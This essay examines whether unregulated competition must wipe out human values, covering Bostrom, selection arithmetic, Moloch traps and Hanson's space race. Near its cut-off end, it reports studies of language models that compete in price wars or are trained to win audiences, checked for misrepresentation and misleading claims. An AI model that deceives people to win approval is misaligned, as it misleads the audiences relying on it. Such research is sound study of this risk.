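# Whether Unregulated Competition Inevitably Eliminates Human Values

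## What the claim says and what would make it true

Organisms, firms, states and ideas compete for limited resources, and those that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of the whole. Biologists call this process selection. They call the rate at which a variant grows or copies itself in a given environment its fitness, a term that implies no judgment of worth. Much of what people care about, such as leisure, art and looking after the weak, uses up resources and may give no competitive advantage in return. Several philosophers and essayists argue that if nobody restrains the competition, those who give these things up will grow at the expense of those who keep them, until these things disappear.

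An everyday case has the same structure. Two firms in one town make the same garden furniture. Both run a free nursery for their staff's children, and both owners are glad to. One year the first owner closes her nursery and cuts her prices by 3 percent, and customers move to her. The second owner can do the same, or he can keep his nursery and lose sales until her firm has the whole market. Both nurseries close in either case, even if neither owner is greedy or dislikes children. If he copies her, their prices are level again, neither firm has gained on the other, and the parents who work for them are worse off.

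It is just as easy to imagine that this never happens. The law may require nurseries. A nursery may pay for itself because parents stay longer at a firm that has one. The second owner may have profit margins high enough to cover the cost for decades. Much of the dispute is about whether such exceptions are lasting features of competition or temporary luck.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its modern form. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed the ways humanity could lose its future and called the slow ones "whimpers". He gave a significant probability to two whimpers, one of which was the erosion of our core values by evolution. An appendix set out the reasoning in eleven steps, which he offered as a suggestive narrative, not as a proof. The steps outlined a longer paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which had circulated in draft since 2001. It developed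 the argument through two scenarios. In one, minds contract out their functions until nobody conscious remains. In the other, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea with an essay on traps in which every competitor sacrifices something they all value and none ends up ahead.

### Which values, and whose work

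Bostrom suggests that much of the meaning of human life depends on enjoying certain things for their own sake. He lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, literature, discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. "Human values" in this debate means roughly that list, together with consciousness, which is necessary for enjoying any of it, and concern for others, especially those who cannot compete. This definition leaves out less admirable things that people also value, such as status, revenge and the defeat of their enemies, which few would regret losing to competition.

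Human values in this sense can exist without humans. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. For him, what matters would survive in a world of machines that joke and fall in love, but not if the machines had no inner life, however rich their world became. He uses "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for flourishing, for an agent that remains conscious and spends some of its resources on pursuits such as humor and love.

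The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three things that are often confused: labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. Suppose parents hire a guard to watch over their children at night. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. If a machine could do the job better at a tenth of the price, the guard would be out of work, but the parents' values would be unaffected and the children would be safer.

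Carlsmith thinks it very likely that advanced machines will eventually beat people at almost every kind of work, and he largely dismisses the hope that customers will always want human priests and poets. But human values could still compete even if human workers cannot, because people might still own and direct the machines. The claim that human values will lose out therefore needs a further premise. One candidate is that people who earn nothing will eventually lose the wealth and political influence they need to direct anything. Another is that it will be hard to make machines pursue what their owners care about. Both are serious worries, but neither follows from the fact that human labour has lost its market value.

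### What losing means

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one type of agent can be "outcompeted", relative and absolute. Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals start with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2 percent a year while their rivals' grows by 3 percent. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents are about 20,000 times richer than when they started, but they hold less than 1 percent of the total wealth, so they have been outcompeted in the relative sense. They are outcompeted in the absolute sense if their rivals also take what they have, leaving them without resources until they die out.

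Only the absolute loss is elimination in the ordinary sense. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom says that whether the relative loss counts as a catastrophe depends on the details, but in his 2004 paper he considers it a disaster even if every eudaemonic agent survives, because the rivals consume space, matter and sunlight that could have been used for something better. That judgment depends as much on a view about value as on any fact about competition. Someone who wants good lives to continue, but does not mind how much of the universe they fill, might not be very troubled by the relative loss.

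Carlsmith also distinguishes between causes of loss. If both furniture makers would rather have nurseries, a binding agreement would let them do so without either losing market position. Without one, they are in negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Arms races are the standard example. Each side builds weapons because the other does, and both would prefer to have smaller arsenals and keep the money.

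But if the first owner wants her firm to grow only for the sake of growth, she lost nothing she valued by closing the nursery, so nobody can offer her anything in exchange for reopening it. Carlsmith's example is a race to colonise space in which one party will burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A rival who wants galaxies for some purpose, even a silly one such as making paperclips, has a reason to sign a pact against burning them, but a power-maximizer, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake, does not. Good values may be at an inherent disadvantage against such an agent. The remedy is then to prevent it from arising or to restrain it, though doing so has its own dangers.

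Carlsmith rightly complains that Alexander's essay does not distinguish these two. An arms race is superficially similar to a population in which people who make no art outbreed those who do, but a treaty that everyone would be glad to sign can end only the arms race.

### Could, tends to, must

People who say that competition destroys human values may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that competition could destroy them, which is true if there is one coherent course of events in which it does. A stronger claim is that competition usually pushes toward destroying them, though other forces may prevent it. How often they do is an empirical question. The strongest claim is that unregulated competition must destroy them, which is false if they survive in even one realistic case.

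Bostrom argues that the bad outcome may be the default, and that if it is, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could steer away from it. He states that he does not claim the outcome will happen, and he sees no strong reason either for or against assuming that future conditions make it the default. He does write in the 2004 paper that eudaemonic qualities would dwindle "inexorably", but on the assumption that eudaemonic living reduces fitness and that some agents take the fitter course while nobody coordinates against them. That conditional claim is close to a tautology, and the open question is whether its assumptions hold. Alexander comes much closer to calling the outcome inevitable. He expects competition to erode every value unless something strong enough to stop it takes charge.

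Bostrom mainly argues against confidence in the opposite outcome, which he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Evolution led from simple replicators to creatures with language and reason, and the last few hundred years have brought longer lives and far greater wealth, so this view holds that we can trust the process to keep leading somewhere good. He has two objections.

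First, the past success may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone intelligent appears. Any observers would still see an unbroken record of success when they looked back, because observers exist only on planets where life survived. The probability that observers find such a record is 1 whether life nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when it is more probable under the first, so the bare fact that we are here supports neither. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

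The objection has limits. Bostrom allows that a close study of the details of evolutionary history might avoid the effect, and *Existential Risks* concedes that the theory behind such reasoning still needs foundational work. The effect also applies only up to the arrival of observers, so it cannot explain away the improvements of the last few centuries. People could have wondered about their origins while hungry and short-lived.

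For those centuries, Bostrom relies on his other objection, that even a robust trend may end when the conditions behind it change. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) prefers the phrase "technological development" to "progress" because the concept of growing technical power doesn't guarantee that things get better. Together, the two objections remove a reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect the worst, and Bostrom asks for agnosticism.

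### What "must" requires

For the strongest version to be true, six premises have to hold together.

1. Competition never ends and nothing controls it. A law that requires nurseries breaks this premise. So does final victory, since a firm with no rivals left can reopen its nursery if the owner still wants one. Bostrom himself allows that a war between eudaemonic agents and more efficient ones might end in a permanent alliance with some eudaemonic agents safely inside it.

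2. Variants that lack the values arise. Somebody has to close the first nursery. In Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", people eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that research does not effectively cease. If minds without our tastes are possible, then, the means to make them will probably come. Having a capability does not imply using it, as he points out, but the 2004 paper gives grounds for expecting that someone will. Error-correcting codes could keep copies of a mind exact, yet learning, enhancement and the recombining of mental parts would still produce surprises, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure in order to multiply. This premise looks strong.

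3. The variants pass on the lack. If the cost-cutting owner's daughter inherits the firm and reopens the nursery, nothing accumulates. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women have nine children on average. Assume that nobody joins from outside and that two children per woman keep the numbers level. Seven of every nine children could then leave without shrinking the sect, but if eight left, it would be dying out despite its enormous families. Value drift, meaning unintended change in what agents or their successors care about, can therefore work for human values as well as against them.

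4. The values go on costing fitness even for an agent that plays as well as possible. A nursery that keeps skilled staff from leaving is no handicap. An owner who loves nurseries might also match her rival's every move and open them once the market is hers. "Must" requires that no such play works in the long run, and of the six premises this is the hardest to establish. Bostrom's case for it is that play and similar pleasures presumably evolved because they were once adaptive, and that nothing guarantees they will stay so. It is a good reason to think the link between what we value and what succeeds can break. Whether it will break is another matter.

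5. No protected niche remains, and no slack, which means resources beyond what survival against competitors requires. The only furniture maker on a remote island can keep its nursery for as long as it likes. Secure property would do much the same for eudaemonic agents in general: in *Existential Risks* they face extinction only where the enforcement of property rights is less than nearly perfect, though Bostrom thinks such enforcement would be hard over cosmic distances. There is an awkwardness here, because enforcing property rights is itself a way of controlling competition. How much law "unregulated" competition may contain is something the claim leaves vague.

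6. There is enough time. In the example of the two growth rates, a gap of one percentage point took five centuries to push the eudaemonic share below 1 percent. A gap of a tenth of a point would take about five thousand years, and a great deal can intervene in five thousand years. Bostrom has two replies. Minds that run on computers might double their numbers in days, which would make the long run short, and agents who see the squeeze coming may drop their unprofitable pursuits before it arrives.

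One lasting failure among the six premises is enough to defeat the claim that competition must eliminate human values. The weaker claim, that it tends to, can survive several failures as long as they are local or temporary. The premises are linked, so it would be a mistake to take comfort from how many must hold at once. Minds that can copy themselves at will would produce more variants, pass on their traits exactly, use up slack and shorten the time required. This single technical change could bring four of the premises much closer to being true together.

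## How selection removes values that cost something

Selection can remove a trait from a population even if those who have it prosper and nobody attacks them. It needs variants that pass on their differences and grow at different rates, but nobody has to intend the result or notice it.

Suppose two families of investors, the Misers and the Patrons, start with equal wealth and earn 5 percent a year. The Misers reinvest everything. The Patrons spend a tenth of their return on music, which they love for its own sake, so their wealth grows by 4.5 percent a year. Each family raises its children to follow its own practice.

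The standard description of such a process is the replicator equation. In words, the rate at which a variant's share of the total changes equals its present share multiplied by the gap between its own growth rate and the average. In symbols:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ is its growth rate, or fitness, and f̄ is the average growth rate, in which each variant counts in proportion to its share. A variant that grows more slowly than the average loses share even if it is growing fast. With only two variants the equation becomes simpler. If x is the Patrons' share and s is the Misers' lead in growth rate, then:

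dx/dt = −s x (1 − x)

The Patrons' share falls fastest when the families' shares are equal. After that it falls more and more slowly, approaching zero without reaching it.

In the example, the ratio of the Patrons' wealth to the Misers' falls by slightly less than half a percent a year (a factor of 1.045/1.05). The Patrons' share of the total falls from 50 percent to 38 percent in a century, 8 percent in five centuries and 1 percent in about 960 years. Their wealth still grows every year, and by then it is more than two billion billion times what they started with. If a year's growth took a hundredth of a year, the same decline would take less than ten years.

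The same taste for music costs the Patrons more in a fast-growing economy, because the Misers' lead is the return multiplied by the fraction of it that the Patrons spend. If both families earned only 1 percent a year, the lead would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point.

All this assumes that Misers' heirs never live like Patrons. If enough of them do, a costly taste can persist. Suppose that each year a thousandth of the Misers' wealth passes to such heirs. The Patrons' share then stops falling at about 21 percent (the conversion rate divided by the growth lead, or 0.001/0.0048), where their gains from converts balance their losses from slower growth. Conversion in the other direction would lower that figure, and Bostrom warns that any drift away from eudaemonic values would need at least as large a flow back.

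### When a smaller share becomes extinction

So far the Patrons have been outcompeted only in the relative sense. But no real fortune can grow two billion billion times, because land, matter and energy run out first. Once total wealth stops growing, the Misers can gain only what the Patrons lose. If property is secure, each group's share stays fixed, and the Patrons keep their music on whatever share they have left. If property is not secure, their relative loss can become an absolute one.

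Bostrom doubts that property would be secure enough. Agents without eudaemonic values might become powerful enough to seize their neighbours' wealth in a coup or a series of small attacks, or they might get governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to gain more than it loses. Productivity alone doesn't guarantee this, since poor raiders have often robbed rich farmers.

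Even when property is secure, Bostrom objects to a relative loss if it involves resources that nobody owns yet. Eudaemonic agents might claim some new territory in space, but their more efficient rivals would reach most of it first, and eventually none would be left. On this view, a smaller share matters only if good uses get less than they could have had. Bostrom accepts that property-owning robots without consciousness could therefore be welcome, even if they reduced the eudaemonic agents' share, as long as they increased the total. By that standard, the Patrons' fall to 1 percent is harmless if the Misers created their own fortune, but a great loss if the two families were dividing up a continent.

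### Why people have escaped so far

Many people spend heavily on things that do not increase their number of descendants, which seems odd if selection works like this. Bostrom explains this by saying that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited desires do not maximise reproduction under present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as sperm banks would accept. Few men do, because people mostly inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which were enough to make people reproduce before modern contraception.

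Bostrom expects that if technology and social arrangements stayed as they are for long enough, people would come to want offspring for their own sake or feel an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural norms favouring large families might spread faster than any gene. He cites a twin study of Western women in which those with a university education had 35 percent lower reproductive fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. Such a difference changes a population only if children inherit its cause, but the daughters of women with little schooling can go to university.

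The economist Thomas Malthus argued that when workers' incomes rise, more of their children survive, until competition for work drives incomes back down. The result is the Malthusian condition, in which population grows until average income only just covers survival and reproduction. In the last two centuries average income rose instead, because economies grew faster than populations. Bostrom attributes the slower population growth to people wanting fewer children than they could support and to each child taking about fifteen years to mature.

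Neither brake need apply to minds that run on computers. An upload is a mind made by scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it as software. A copy of an upload is an adult immediately, so uploads could double their numbers in days. Suppose each upload initially earns 1,000 times its running costs, the number of uploads doubles every week, and their total income stays the same. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads, and the average one can no longer cover its costs. Extra workers would produce extra income, but not without limit. As Bostrom points out, even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population would need them. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

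Ten weeks is far too short if somebody must first build a computer for each copy. But a shortage of computers would not keep incomes high, because uploads that wanted to copy themselves would bid for the machines until a new copy could barely cover its running costs. A more serious limitation is that the argument is about averages. A woman who owns a power station and never copies herself is no poorer when a billion poor copies of other people bring the average down. She would become poor only if she depended on wages or lost her property. The Malthusian condition would quickly eliminate workers' slack, but owners could keep theirs for as long as the law protected their property.

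Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper gives two further reasons to think that the present is a poor guide. First, income per head cannot rise for ever on fixed resources, so population might eventually catch up even without uploads. Second, technology now changes so fast that the conditions favouring a practice disappear before it can spread everywhere. If innovation slows down, selection will have time to act.

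Assadi grants that people seem to have a good deal of choice at present. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks makes them less competitive, and some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage. But his argument about speed may be too cautious, because selection depends on how many generations pass between changes in technology. Minds that doubled in number every few days could go through a hundred generations in a year, so selection among them might not have to wait for innovation to slow down.

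### Why one group cannot easily hold out

Suppose the Patrons have their own country, where the law obliges everyone to spend a tenth of their returns on music. No citizen can now get ahead of another by giving up music. But the country still grows by only 4.5 percent a year, and if a neighbouring country of Misers grows by 5 percent, the Patrons' country will fall further and further behind, just as Patron families did. Bostrom makes this objection to every local attempt to protect eudaemonic life, because selection continues between societies even when it is stopped within one. The exception is a policy that does not slow growth overall, for example because music makes people better workers. Bostrom therefore thinks that protecting eudaemonic life requires a singleton, which has no outside rivals, although Assadi thinks that strong treaties or a strong advantage for defenders might also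 be enough.

Selection between countries is crude, however. There are only about two hundred of them, and conquest has eliminated very few since 1945. With so few cases, luck matters a lot, and good or bad government can easily outweigh a difference of half a percentage point in growth. The argument is stronger where the competing groups are numerous and short-lived, as firms are and groups of uploads might be.

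A group may also give up its values long before anyone beats it. The Patrons' government can work out that its share of the two countries' wealth will fall from half to 38 percent in a century. If it fears an invasion, it may close the concert halls now. Bostrom's point that groups may surrender their values early applies only to groups that need their share of wealth for something, such as defence. A monastery that does not mind its share of the national economy shrinking has no reason to sell its organ.

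Historians would have to establish whether anything like this has happened. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to society and culture, but he denies that social scientists must therefore change much about how they work. That seems right for the replicator equation, which holds for any population whose members grow at different rates and can't be used to identify which practices made them grow.

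### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical case is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than foragers, so farming communities grew larger, and when they fought foragers over land they tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. The popular science writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake our species ever made. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it and no Stone Age authority could have decided for the whole world.

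In a footnote, Assadi describes this account as "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence. Archaeologists have long argued about how much farming spread through farmers moving and how much through foragers copying them. Copying fits his account if the foragers were under pressure. But some may have taken up crops because they liked having a store of grain or wanted to stay in one place, and it is hard to infer motives from bones and pollen. Competition with farmers also cannot explain why the first farmers began farming, because they had no farming neighbours.

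If Assadi is right about all of it, competition made ordinary life worse for a very long time. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the median person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Yet farmers went on singing, joking and looking after their sick. One reason may be that selection can only act on variants that exist, and nobody could replace the farmers with workers who had no capacity for affection or play. The spread of farming is good evidence that competition can push people into a life few of them would have chosen, but weak evidence about whether it eliminates what they value. A world in which people could design minds would be a much harder test of whether those values survive.

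### Schmookler's tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) puts war at the centre of his theory of social evolution. He asks us to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another. They can live in peace if all of them choose it. But if one is bent on conquest, it may destroy a neighbour and take its land, or conquer a neighbour and remake it to serve the conquerors. Another tribe may flee to a poorer place and leave its territory to the growing empire. Another may defend itself successfully, but only by becoming more like the aggressor in its weapons and organisation. In every case the aggressor's ways spread. A single tribe can therefore force the struggle on all the others, and no tribe can end it alone.

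Schmookler's parable adds a way for a competitive disadvantage to end in extinction, which the example of the Misers and Patrons lacked. Fitness for his tribes is also the ability to take and hold land, rather than the saving that put the Misers ahead.

Imitation can be the quickest of the four outcomes, because people see the danger coming. Schmookler compares them with a population of moths that predators had unwittingly made darker. Moths with human intelligence, he says, would have looked for ways to darken themselves.

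Schmookler dates the process from the beginning of food production. Foragers lived within narrow natural limits, so their societies differed too little for selection among them to have much effect. Farming allowed societies to grow indefinitely and to organise themselves in many different ways. As they grew, they came into contact with one another, and there was no higher authority to keep order. He argues that selection would eventually favour peoples who wanted power beyond any material need, which are the power-maximizers Carlsmith worries about.

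A reader objected that societies in New Guinea without cities or empires fought one another chronically. Schmookler answered that by "civilized" he means every society that has begun producing its own food, which includes New Guinea's gardeners. His answer would not account for frequent war among foragers, and anthropologists disagree sharply about how common such war was.

Schmookler claims that the ways of power must "gradually yet inexorably" become universal, but he admits that weak societies can survive beside strong ones for centuries. Distance protected the civilised societies of Asia until European power reached them during the past three centuries, though he thinks no society is out of reach any longer. He also observes that wars among the industrial powers of Europe, and Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, changed the losers' cultures rather little. He expects conquest to change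 the losers' culture most where the victors won because of a cultural difference that affects power.

These qualifications matter for human values because a people that lost for lack of iron must learn to make iron but can keep its poetry. Poetry is in danger only when the contest is so close that even the few resources spent on it might decide the outcome. Schmookler's list also doesn't separately include an alliance of peaceful tribes that hold off the aggressor together. He might call that imitation, since the allies would have to arm themselves, but they could put most of the weapons away afterwards.

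### Whether technology leaves a choice

Dafoe's work is about technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people want. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars such as Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner described technology almost as an independent agent. A later generation, the social constructivists, objected that historians who look closely at any invention find only people making decisions. For example, nobody knew at first what a bicycle would look like, and several ideas of it competed. Some critics also object that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives.

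In his 2015 paper on determinism, Dafoe attributed to competition the influence that earlier writers had attributed to technology itself. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only creates options, while military and economic competition forces people to take them. Many groups can ignore a new device, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. The constructivists can still be right about bicycles, because people have plenty of choice between designs that work about equally well, but they have much less when one design wins wars. Dafoe thinks the constructivists' close studies of single decisions are valuable but cannot explain trends that last for centuries.

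Historians dispute how much weapons constrained states' choices, even in Europe. According to one well-known account, gunpowder and new fortresses forced European states to raise much larger armies. *Guns and Government (2017)*, a comparison of Europe and Japan, points out that Edward I's medieval castles in Wales were as hard to besiege as many sixteenth-century forts, yet did not lead to armies of the later size. European armies grew in three stages with stable periods between them, and policy, administration and economic conditions had much more to do with this growth than any mechanical response to new weapons. This counts against technology as the driving force, but less against competition, since rulers may have improved their administrations because their rivals had.

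Some evidence also suggests that societies had more room to differ than determinists suppose. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collected cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, but had doubts about how relevant they are to the modern era. Formal models do not settle the matter either. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, the historian Tonio Andrade (2016) examined two attempts to explain the rise of the West, Ian Morris's index of social development and Philip Hoffman's model of military power. His title strongly suggests that he has a low opinion of such models.

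A society that gave up a decisive weapon and came to no harm would be the hardest case for Dafoe to explain. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in a 1979 book that Japan had done so. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had prevailed over swords in Japan by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for more than two hundred years, until the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived.

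Japanese historians reject this story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that the 1588 order to disarm villagers in practice mainly regulated who could carry swords, which marked a person's rank. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops from animals. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200.

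So Japan did not give up the gun. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1867, restricted gunmaking, and firearms developed little under them. But they had also ended the wars between the great lords and cut off most contact with foreigners. With nobody to fight, they had little reason to pay for better guns. The Japanese neglected a military advantage they did not need, rather than sacrificing one for their values as in Perrin's story. This still fits Dafoe's claim that competition drives adoption, because the neglect lasted only as long as the isolation. Perry's warships came in 1853, and within two decades the shogunate had fallen and a new government was building a modern army.

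The shoguns could suppress competition inside Japan but not between Japan and the rest of the world, as Bostrom's argument about local powers would predict. However, the outside pressure took more than two centuries to arrive. The new government then abolished the samurai class and introduced conscription, but some practices that did not help win wars, such as writing haiku, survived.

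## How rivals make one another worse off

The Misers gained something by living without music, but in a multipolar trap every competitor makes the same sacrifice and none ends up ahead. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) lists ten such traps, including arms races, cancer and governments that cut taxes to lure businesses from one another. The title refers to a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children.

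His clearest example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1. With a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while the others earn $699.

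Switching off pays whatever the other farmers do, because it always saves the owner $300 and costs him $1. As more of them notice this, everyone's earnings fall:

| Farms without a filter | Each earns without a filter | Each earns with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. Steve cannot fix this alone, because with 400 filters off he earns $600, and switching his own back on would cut that to $301. In Alexander's story, he persuades all the others except one man to sign a pact to use filters. That man then earns $999 until the rest begin to copy him.

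Alexander draws a general principle from such cases. In a competition for one thing, such as profit, someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else. Those who do so prosper, and the rest die out. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off. Alexander predicts that the process continues "until all other values that can be traded off have been". The discussion forum LessWrong quotes this passage, including the prediction, to explain the idea.

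The lake example does not support that prediction. The farmers lose only one thing, the profit they were competing for. The furniture makers who closed their nurseries illustrate the principle better, but they also lost only one thing.

### What keeps the traps from closing

Alexander accepts that people still have a great deal that competition could have taken from them, and he gives four reasons. First, resources are sometimes plentiful. The first animals to reach a dead whale on the ocean floor have more food than they can eat, so they need not compete until they have multiplied. Second, physical limits restrict what can be sacrificed, since a slave owner who never let his slaves eat or sleep would get very little work from them. Third, firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, so competition between them partly serves what people want. Fourth, people coordinate through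 laws, customs and friendships to rule out some sacrifices.

He expects technology to weaken all four. Minds that can copy themselves would multiply until they had used up any surplus. Drugs could replace sleep, and robots don't need it. If machines take over paid work, most people will have little money to spend, so firms will have little reason to please them. He has most hope for coordination, which technology could also improve, but he fears inventions such as cryptocurrencies that might put some activities beyond any government's reach.

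Technology can also make a trap easier to escape. If a better filter cost $5 a month instead of $300, a farmer would gain far less by cheating, and cheap sensors in the water could help identify cheaters. In many places, new solar panels now produce electricity more cheaply than new coal plants, so a power company can pollute less without giving up profit. Except in the case of coordination, Alexander mostly asks how each restraint on competition might fail, not how it might become stronger.

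In a 2019 reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that competition destroys everything else people value only when it is close to perfect, and that perfect competition is rare. In the economist's perfect market, many sellers offer the same product, buyers compare them all without effort, and anyone can set up in business. The price falls until it only just covers costs, and a seller who spends a penny on anything else goes bankrupt. Few people work under such conditions. A dentist whose patients dislike travelling, for example, can close on Fridays to paint and lose only a few of them. Mowshowitz does think that competition is fierce in some places. His essay opens a series on large corporations, where he believes managers competing for promotion give up their honesty and their family lives.

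A simulation gives his argument some support. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms sold the same good for 365 simulated days, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. The firms were run by language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write their own. In price wars the models failed to limit their price cuts, though some did worse than others. The experimenters then added firms designed to steady the market. When each customer could discover only one firm, which eased the pressure to cut prices, three of these stabilizing firms brought the bankruptcy rate down to between 13 and 20 percent. When customers could discover five, more than 65 percent went bankrupt even with five stabilizing firms.

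That kind of ignorance may not last. The painter would lose some of her Fridays if a website compared every dentist in the region by price. But new slack keeps appearing, because whoever invents a better drill can charge extra for it until others copy the design. Mowshowitz is right that competition has left most people plenty of room so far, but that doesn't answer Alexander's worry about the future, since the animals around the whale also have plenty of room at first. People will keep that room only if they go on creating slack as fast as competition uses it up.

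The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander tacitly assumes people are 100 percent selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95 percent selfish.

A little unselfishness does little to curb a strong temptation, but it may be enough to pay for an institution that removes the temptation. In the lake example, suppose each farmer gives his own dollar a weight of 95 and anyone else's dollar a weight of 5. Switching off his filter gains him $299. His waste costs his 999 neighbours $999 in all, but to him that is only as bad as losing about $53, so he switches the filter off. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to leave it on. But if every farmer gave 5 percent of his $700 to a common fund, they would have $35,000 a month for inspectors.

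### A race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a trap on a much larger scale. In his model, space is mostly empty, with a few "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which uses the resources there to launch more seeds. A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, but it leaves later. The colonists also choose how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how well they are hardened against dust and cosmic rays.

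The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next oases is:

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources the colony has gathered during its stay, minus those used for its launching equipment. C is the resources needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. If a flight covers distance x, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the stay, the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T.

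Suppose each colony at the front delivers two surviving seeds. Some of their descendants could then leave a little earlier, deliver slightly fewer surviving seeds, and pull ahead while still growing in number, becoming the new front. This repeats until the front moves at the highest speed at which each colony can still replace itself (G = 1). All the growth at the oases then goes to replacing the seeds that die between them, which leaves the leading colonists no slack.

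When groups compete to settle stars, those who stay to enjoy each one can lose almost all the others to those who move on sooner. In an invented example, Settlers and Sprinters both travel 10 light years between stars at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Settlers stay 480 years at each star and Sprinters stay 80. After 10,000 years, the Settlers have spread 200 light years from home and the Sprinters 1,000, so the Sprinters have reached 125 times the volume of space.

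Hanson assumes that the colonists' values vary or change, that the colonies are free to act on them, and that the wave has travelled far enough for selection to take effect. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and, most importantly, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so whoever lands on one first keeps it. He thinks such rights would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If a court could reserve a star for the Settlers, the Sprinters would gain nothing by reaching it first.

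He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind the front would try to catch up rather than stay to build "stable long-lasting civilizations", which the first colonists may have wanted. The race would then use up the most accessible resources and select against the people who wanted them for anything other than racing.

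The colonization wave in Hanson's model destroys less than the paper's title suggests. Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, so in his model the wave leaves behind large quantities of starlight and matter that could not support rapid growth. Patient colonists might follow and live on what remains. By his calculation, a second wave from the same origin, traveling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would still reach about half as much space. He says that leaving out slower waves with different preferences is perhaps his most serious omission. The omission matters a great deal for the survival of human values, because people with no chance of leading the expansion might still have good lives behind it.

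On a mailing list, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that short flights mean many generations, and so many chances for selection to act. Its own model of long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources, but that model is not designed for speed, and the paper allows that competition among the settlers might lead them to other strategies.

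### Training machines to win an audience

Nobody can run Hanson's race in a laboratory, but El and Zou (2025) tested in *Moloch's Bargain* whether language models that learn to win customers also learn to mislead them. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, three jobs: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another language model played an audience of twenty characters, who said what they thought of the messages and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the majority's choice. In a second form of training, which they called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought.

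The trained models usually beat their untrained versions in direct contests. El and Zou used a further language model to check the messages for faults such as claims that the product description did not support. These are four of the results for text feedback:

| Job and model | Contests won against untrained version | Fault | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
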